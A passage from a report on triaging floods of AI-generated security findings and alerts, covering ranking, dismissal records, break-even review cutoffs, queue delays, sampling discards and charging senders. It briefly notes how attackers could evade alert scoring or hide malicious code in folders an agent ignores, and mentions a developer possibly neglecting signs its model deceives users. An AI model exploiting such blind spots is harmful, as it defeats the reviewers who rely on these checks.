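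Uetz and colleagues tested the idea on eight sets of alerts. They scored each alert using the alerts around it, instead of adding up a total for each machine, and then ranked the whole queue. The scores used five signs of risk: the rule's severity, the number and variety of nearby alerts, the alert's rarity and whether it occurred at irregular times.

The measure of success was the probability that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect order scores 1.

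| Ranking method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.50 |
| Rarity, over a day | 0.48 |
| Irregular timing, over a day | 0.57 |
| Severity of the rule | 0.72 |
| Number of alerts, over a minute | 0.81 |
| Variety of alerts, over an hour | 0.87 |
| All five combined | 0.92 |
| All five combined, using only earlier alerts | 0.75 |

For the combined rankings, the researchers set the weights for each dataset using the other seven, so the scores reflect performance on unfamiliar data. The version that scored 0.92 also uses alerts that arrive afterwards, so it has to wait, for example for half an hour. A team that needs to respond immediately would need the version that ranks alerts at once, which scored 0.75, only slightly better than sorting by severity.

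In the two datasets with the smallest share of attack alerts, the combined ranking put nearly all of those alerts in the top 10% of the queue. In one, the top 10% contained 43 of the 44 attack alerts, compared with about 29 when the queue was sorted by severity. In the other, it contained 50 of 51, compared with about eight. But attacks were so rare that more than 95% of the 919 alerts in the top 10% of the first queue were still false.

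Seven of the datasets came from test networks with simulated users. The eighth combined real activity at a company with a simulated attack, and the ranking worked well there too. Attackers who know about the scoring could spread out their actions to keep their scores low. Uetz and colleagues did not study analysts at work, so they can't say whether the ranking reduces fatigue.

### Remembering dismissed AI findings

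A record of dismissed findings lets an AI search hide known false alarms, as exclusions do for a detection rule. Suppose the repeated scan from the earlier example returns its 999 false findings along with nine new real problems. If the software recognises and hides 95% of the old false findings, about 50 remain and precision rises from below 1% to 15%. But if it matches findings too loosely and also hides three of the nine new problems, the list is still short and nobody notices that they are missing.

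Vercel's DeepSec applies this remedy to AI findings, but its matching can hide a bug that returns after a fix. Guan and colleagues measured how accurately a similar memory dismissed alerts, but the alerts came from a conventional code scanner. The advice about review dates and narrow exclusions was written for detection rules and applies to AI findings only by analogy.

By that analogy, each dismissal should cover a specific claim about specific text or code and include the reason, which determines when to reopen the dismissal. If two clauses don't really conflict, the dismissal can stand until somebody edits one of them. If a server has a weak key but will shut down in March, the dismissal should expire in March, because the finding is correct and only the planned shutdown makes it harmless.

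An agent can also keep checking dismissed items and log what it finds without notifying the reviewer, so that old exclusions don't stay in place just because nobody sees what they hide. If a dismissal that once hid two findings a month starts hiding 200, there is a reason to review it. Broad dismissals are especially risky where people may be hiding something. If an agent learns to ignore everything in a folder of test files, an attacker could put malicious code there.

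### Merging findings with one cause

The GitHub Security Lab and Sami and colleagues have merged duplicate AI findings. Their figures show how much shorter the lists became, but not how often merging combined two different problems. That error is unlikely when two findings cite the same two clauses in reverse order, but quite possible when merging similar bug reports.

Merging findings that are wrong for the same reason would save more time. If an agent overlooks one protection in a web framework and reports 200 vulnerabilities as a result, the reviewer should have to explain the protection only once. The agent should then check that the protection applies in all 200 places, because any place without it may be a real vulnerability. The merged entry also needs to list every location, so that a reviewer can split it if the causes turn out to differ.

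The idea of adding up an agent's weak findings is borrowed by analogy from risk-based alerting, which does this with network alerts. For example, an agent that checks a company's payments might find that one supplier has changed its bank account, skipped an invoice number and billed just below the approval limit. None of these alone would justify an investigation, but together they might. Uetz and colleagues' results suggest that different kinds of findings should count for more than repeats of the same one.

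The analogy is imperfect because an agent often looks harder at a supplier once it has found something odd, and the extra checking may raise the supplier's score. Large suppliers also collect more findings simply because they send more invoices, so a fair score has to allow for the number of items the agent checked.

### Ranking by probability and severity

A reviewer who can't read everything should start where reading is likely to prevent the most harm. A simple estimate multiplies the probability that a finding is real by the cost of missing it. The figures here are invented:

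| Finding | Probability | Cost if missed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies give different deadlines | 90% | $100 | $90 |
| A contract omits a price limit | 40% | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| A login page accepts any password | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 |

Sorting by probability alone would reverse this order. If the findings take different amounts of time to check, the reviewer can rank them by expected cost divided by the minutes needed.

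Researchers have tested parts of this approach on AI findings, including CLAIRE's probability scores for Wikipedia facts and the GitHub Security Lab's severity filter. Both did better than chance but made mistakes. Multiplying the probability and severity estimates is standard in risk analysis, but this report applies it without a test of whether it helps people review AI findings.

The severity estimate is probably less reliable than the probability estimate. When a model rates nearly every finding as high or critical, as Claude did in Garrity's comparison, sorting by severity hardly changes the order. Exaggerated severity also does more damage when it is multiplied by probability. If the model rates a false finding as 100 times as severe as it would be if true, the finding can rise to the top even with a probability of 5%. A team can limit this by replacing the model's rating with the average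 rating its reviewers gave to past findings of the same kind.

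## How many findings to show, and how to check what was left out

A ranked list still needs a cutoff. Reviewing a finding pays off on average if:

probability that it is real × value of acting on it > cost of review

Dividing both sides by the value gives the break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost of review ÷ value of acting on a real finding

If a review costs $36, as Contrast Security estimates, and each real problem is worth $1,000 to confirm, reviewing a finding breaks even when it has a 3.6% chance of being real. At that rate, a team that reviewed 1,000 findings would spend $36,000 and confirm about 36 problems, worth $36,000.

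The value of acting varies enormously, so the right cutoff does too. The values here are invented:

| Problem | Value of acting | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two policies give different deadlines | $100 | 36% |
| An ordinary software flaw | $1,000 | 3.6% |
| A login page accepts any password | $200,000 | 0.018% |
| A rare catastrophe | $100 million | 0.000036% |

A search for catastrophic problems could be worthwhile even if it produced only false alarms for years. But nobody can reliably tell a one in 3 million chance from a one in 3 billion chance, and a cutoff calculated from such probabilities would justify reviewing almost anything that a model calls catastrophic. A fixed budget for reviewing these findings is safer.

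Review costs also vary. A vulnerability report may take hours to days to evaluate, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026). At Contrast's rate of $72 an hour, 16 hours of review cost $1,152, which is more than a flaw worth $1,000 would justify even if it were certain to be real.

The cutoff applies to each finding's chance of being real, not to the average across the list. Suppose a list has 50 findings with a 60% chance of being real and 950 with a 1% chance. Its expected precision is about 4%, which is above the break-even point of 3.6%. But reviewing the 950 weak findings would cost $34,200 and return about $9,500.

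The value of a valid finding should also be net of whatever the organisation spends after confirming the problem. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models an organisation that gains ten units from each valid report, pays a bounty of about two for it, and spends one unit processing each report, valid or not. The organisation breaks even when the probability that a report is valid is 1 ÷ (10 − 2), or about 13%. If the organisation never fixes the problem, the value of the finding is close to zero.

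### When reviewers run out of time

The break-even rule applies only if the team can always buy another review for $36. If the team's hours are fixed, reviewing one finding leaves less time for the others, so the team has to raise the cutoff until the list fits the time available.

A team also needs some spare capacity. In a simple queue, where findings arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the mean wait in days, including the review itself, is:

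1 ÷ (reviews the team can do per day − findings that arrive per day)

For a team that can do 20 reviews a day:

| Findings per day | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 days |
| 19 | 1 day |
| 19.8 | 5 days |
| 21 | No stable average; the backlog grows by about one finding a day |

The wait grows sharply near the limit because the team can't save unused time from a quiet day for a busy one. AI scans may cause longer waits than the formula predicts because they often deliver findings in batches, like the 45 that curl received in one email.

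Anthropic's review programme has far more findings than it can keep up with. Between May 22 and November 2, its outside firms reviewed roughly 4,500 findings, or 27 a day. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 31,600 candidates would take more than three years, even if the models found nothing new. In mid-2026, VulnCheck estimated that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear. Anthropic says it has also not yet reported many confirmed findings because of limited capacity.

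Higher precision may not relieve a queue if volume grows faster. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Casey Ellis, who helped build the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, reports figures from a talk about Microsoft's queue. Submissions have risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month, while the share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has fallen to 24%. That is still about 2,400 a month, more than twice the total Microsoft used to receive. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported issue does not exist, so these reports alone would occupy about 15 people full time.

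### Why a longer list may find less

Suppose the team with time for 20 reviews a day receives 40 findings a day, 10% of them real. It reviews 20 of them in no particular order and sees two real problems. If the search expands to 200 findings a day with the same precision, the team still sees two real problems a day.

If the extra findings are less reliable and precision drops to 5%, the team sees only one real problem a day. It may miss even that one, because people can become less careful when most of what they review is useless. If reviewers reject 30% of real findings, the team confirms an average of 0.7 problems a day.

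A longer list helps only if its ranking puts more real problems among the findings the team has time to check. The 200 findings at 10% precision include 20 real problems. If the ranking puts five of them in the first 20 places, the team sees more real problems each day than it could have found in the shorter list.

Ranking also determines which findings wait. If 21 findings arrive each day and five are serious, a team that reviews those five first can handle them promptly while the minor ones pile up. Deliberately discarding the lowest-ranked findings, and keeping a record of them, would be better than letting them expire unread.

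curl tried closing the queue altogether, refusing vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg writes that the maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to features and documentation they had neglected. Only one report arrived, at his private email address, and he ignored it. No emergency followed, and no worried company bought a support contract to get help during the break.

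Stenberg did not know whether attackers had benefited, and a month without a known emergency is weak evidence about rare, serious flaws. He expected a rush of delayed reports with more duplicates than usual. The reports did come back, reaching about ten a day for part of October.

### Sampling what was withheld

Any cutoff hides some real problems, and a team can't tell how many from the findings that passed it. To estimate the number, the team can review a random sample of the discarded findings.

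Suppose an agent discards 30,000 findings, and reviewers check 300 of them at random and find no real problems. If 1% of the discards were real problems, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The team can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the discards were real, which could still mean about 300 missed problems.

If the team had confirmed 200 problems from the findings it did show, the cutoff might have hidden none or as many as 300. The share of flagged problems that reached the team could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A larger sample narrows the range, but the cost rises quickly:

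| Discards reviewed, none real | Upper limit on the share that are real | Upper limit among 30,000 | Cost at $36 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 900 | $3,600 |
| 300 | 1% | 300 | $10,800 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 | $108,000 |

For samples of this size, if none of the reviewed findings is real, the upper limit on the share of real problems is roughly 3 divided by the number reviewed. If one of the 300 is real, the best estimate is 100 problems among the 30,000, and the upper limit rises to about 470.

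These limits assume that reviewers recognise every real problem they see. If they miss 30%, finding nothing in a sample of 300 is consistent with about 430 real problems among the discards. Reviewers who know they are reading discards may also expect to find nothing, so the team should mix the sample into the ordinary queue without labelling it.

Reviewing extra discards from just below the cutoff will probably turn up more real problems, but it leaves fewer reviews for the rest. Suppose the team uses half of its 300 reviews on the 2,000 discards nearest the cutoff. Even if the other 150 reviews turn up no real problems, as many as 550 of the remaining 28,000 discards could be real problems.

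The sample should cover every step that removes findings, including failed verification, merging and old dismissals. In GitHub and Microsoft's MDASH pilot, for example, such a sample would help show how many real problems the pipeline discarded.

Sampling discarded findings also uses review capacity. If 19 findings arrive each day and the team adds one discard to review, it has no slack left, and in a simple queue the backlog would grow without limit. The team has to raise its cutoff slightly to make room.

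### Planting known problems

A sample of discards can't reveal problems that the search never flagged. To measure those misses, a team can plant known problems in a copy of the material and count how many remain after each stage. Suppose it plants 100. The search flags 90, verification passes 86 of those, and reviewers confirm 69. Sensitivity is then 69% for the whole process and 90% for the search alone. Reviewers fail to confirm 17 of the planted problems, more than the 10 that the search misses.

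Known past problems can serve the same purpose. Microsoft tested MDASH on old Windows vulnerabilities, and InfoQ (2026) reports that it found 96% of one set of 28 and all of another set of seven. Because the samples were small, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 84% for the first set and 65% for the second. These limits apply only to vulnerabilities like those tested, which somebody had already found.

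A team can test its reviewers by slipping findings with known answers into their queue. The test findings should include false ones, because a reviewer who accepts everything would score perfectly if every finding were real. A single expert may not be a reliable standard. Laszka and colleagues cite an experiment in which 30 people reviewed a small web application containing seven vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have found them all about 95% of the time.

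Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests, but not which findings are tests. The team has to remove the tests before anyone acts on them. Sending fake reports to an outside project without its consent would waste volunteers' time.

### Charging the sender

Someone other than the sender usually has to review a report. In February 2026, LeadDev's *Open source has a big AI slop problem* included an account from Marty Haught of Ruby Central, which supports the Ruby programming language's package service, RubyGems. He said that reviewing 20 to 50 reports in a week could take a full day, compared with perhaps 15 minutes previously, and that RubyGems had not received a valid report in months.

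In Laszka and colleagues' model, hackers who face no penalty for invalid reports spend no time checking their discoveries. A check takes time and earns them nothing, since they can collect the same bounties by submitting everything. Laszka and colleagues compared three rules that change this incentive. The table shows how much each could improve the organisation's net benefit at its best setting:

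| Rule | All hackers equally good at checking | Some worse at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Accept reports only from hackers with a good record | 70% | 31% |
| Limit the number of reports per hacker | 55% | 13% |
| Deduct money for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

Deductions work best when hackers differ in ability, because each hacker can decide how much checking is worthwhile. Limiting the number of reports is the riskiest rule, because a badly chosen limit can leave the organisation worse off than having no rule. The percentages come from a model whose inputs the researchers chose, not from real programmes.

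The bug bounty platform HackerOne said that 54% of its submissions were invalid before it began trying to improve them. The share fell to around 25% after it required a minimum accuracy record and limited the number of submissions. That figure does not show how many valid reports the rules kept out.

*Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, a post on the programmer Bram Cohen's blog, proposes a deposit of about $100, refunded for honest mistakes. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and a report has a 1% chance of being valid. Sending the report earns an average of $10 without a deposit, but loses an average of $89 if the sender forfeits $100 whenever the report is invalid. Only reports with a chance above about 9% are worth sending. But with a $20,000 bounty, the 1% report would still be worth sending, so the deposit has to rise with the reward.

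The idea predates AI reports. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006), Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash proposed an "attention bond" for unwanted messages, which makes the sender risk a sum set by the recipient. They argued that a flat tax on messages can block valuable ones and still let harmful ones through.

Deposits create their own problems. The blog post acknowledges that scammers could set up fake bounty programmes and keep the fees, and that people may argue over which mistakes were honest. A reader suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity, which would remove the financial incentive to reject good reports. Stenberg told LeadDev that deposits conflict with open source's commitment to being accessible. Deposits also make little sense where there is no bounty, as at curl now, because the sender would be risking money to help the project for free.

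### Barriers that keep out good reports

Ellis calls restricting who can submit reports a "Band-Aid". He accepts it as a way to buy time but thinks it is wrong as a long-term solution, because a vulnerability is a real risk whatever the reputation of the person who found it. He would rather improve reports through education and better tools for researchers.

Ellis also thinks the queues need to change. Bugcrowd and others designed theirs so that a real vulnerability would never be rejected, a principle he still supports. A false positive wastes an hour, while wrongly rejecting a report means losing the bug, the goodwill of the person who found it and perhaps that of the next person to find it. But giving every plausible report the benefit of the doubt works only while plausible but wrong reports are rare. Ellis is right that a miss is usually far worse than an extra review, but a team without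 spare hours can't act on every finding that passes the break-even rule.

Rules based on reputation are hardest on newcomers, who have no record. LeadDev raises the same concern about networks in which existing members vouch for new contributors. HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* describes a compromise that lets people below the required standard submit a limited number of reports. An organisation could also read a random sample of the reports it would otherwise refuse, to estimate how many valid ones it would miss.

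Asking for evidence is fairer to newcomers than asking for a reputation. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub requires bounty reports to include a working proof of concept and expects researchers to validate the output of any AI tool before submitting it. Reports on topics it lists as ineligible may harm the sender's reputation. But a strict demand for proof excludes real flaws that are hard to reproduce.

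Some maintainers also want a proposed fix. FFmpeg is a video project run by volunteers. After Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in its code for a 30-year-old video game, FFmpeg complained that large companies use AI to find flaws and leave volunteers to fix them. ReversingLabs, a security company, quotes FFmpeg as saying that Google "should send patches". Anthropic promises in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* to include a candidate patch when its tools produce one, and to try to agree on a sustainable pace before sending a project large numbers of findings.

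A patch still needs review, though, and an outsider may not understand the code well enough to write a good one. Steve Ruiz, who founded the drawing software tldraw, suggested to LeadDev that outsiders instead describe problems and maintainers guide AI tools in fixing them.

### Letting the recipient choose

With opt-in delivery, the people who review the findings decide whether they are worth the time. While Anthropic's researchers were validating their first Firefox bug, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla looked at a few validated findings, then asked Anthropic to send the rest in bulk without validating them. Mozilla could presumably judge them faster than Anthropic could, and a crash is easy to rerun.

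Few small projects could handle that volume. Anthropic also generally limits OSS Scanner to established projects that are important to infrastructure or security, so new projects do not usually qualify.

### Leaving the search to the owner

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). For years he taught new team members to give vulnerability reports special treatment, because researchers offered rare insight and kept it confidential until a fix was ready. He now argues that both reasons have largely disappeared. Maintainers and attackers can run the same models as outside researchers, and the hard part is now deciding which findings are real. An unknown outsider can't help much with that, so a maintainer may as well read the output of their own scan.

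Valsorda at first thought curl's July break went too far. By the time he wrote the post, he could no longer argue that answering vulnerability reports was the best way to protect users.

An owner who runs the search must supply both the computing and the reviewers, and so has a reason to stop when further findings aren't worth reading. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, now scans its own code with AI, helped by a donation from Anthropic. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* attributes this decision to useful results from earlier scans of two projects and the growing number of AI-generated reports from outsiders.

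Valsorda and Ellis disagree mainly about how much an outside report adds. If the owner's own scan would find 90% of the same problems in time, the average benefit of an outside report falls from $1,000 to $100, and the break-even probability rises from 3.6% to 36%. If the owner would find only 10% of them, the break-even probability rises only to 4%. The evidence suggests the real share is somewhere in between, because different models often find different flaws, but Anthropic has also reported bugs that maintainers had already fixed. Valsorda's argument is therefore strongest for projects that regularly scan their own code with several good models.

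Many projects can't afford to do that. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a paper written for the Association for Computing Machinery's policy council, warning that people still have to assess the extra output even if its quality improves. The Apache Software Foundation brought in about $2.4 million in 2024, and most users of open-source software pay nothing. Companies that depend on a project could pay for its reviewers, which would put the cost on those who benefit.

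An owner may also prefer not to search for problems. A company's managers might not want an agent to search their own expense claims, and an AI developer might be slow to investigate signs that its model deceives users. An outside search is valuable here because the owner doesn't control it, but a deposit or an opt-in rule would let the owner block unwelcome findings.
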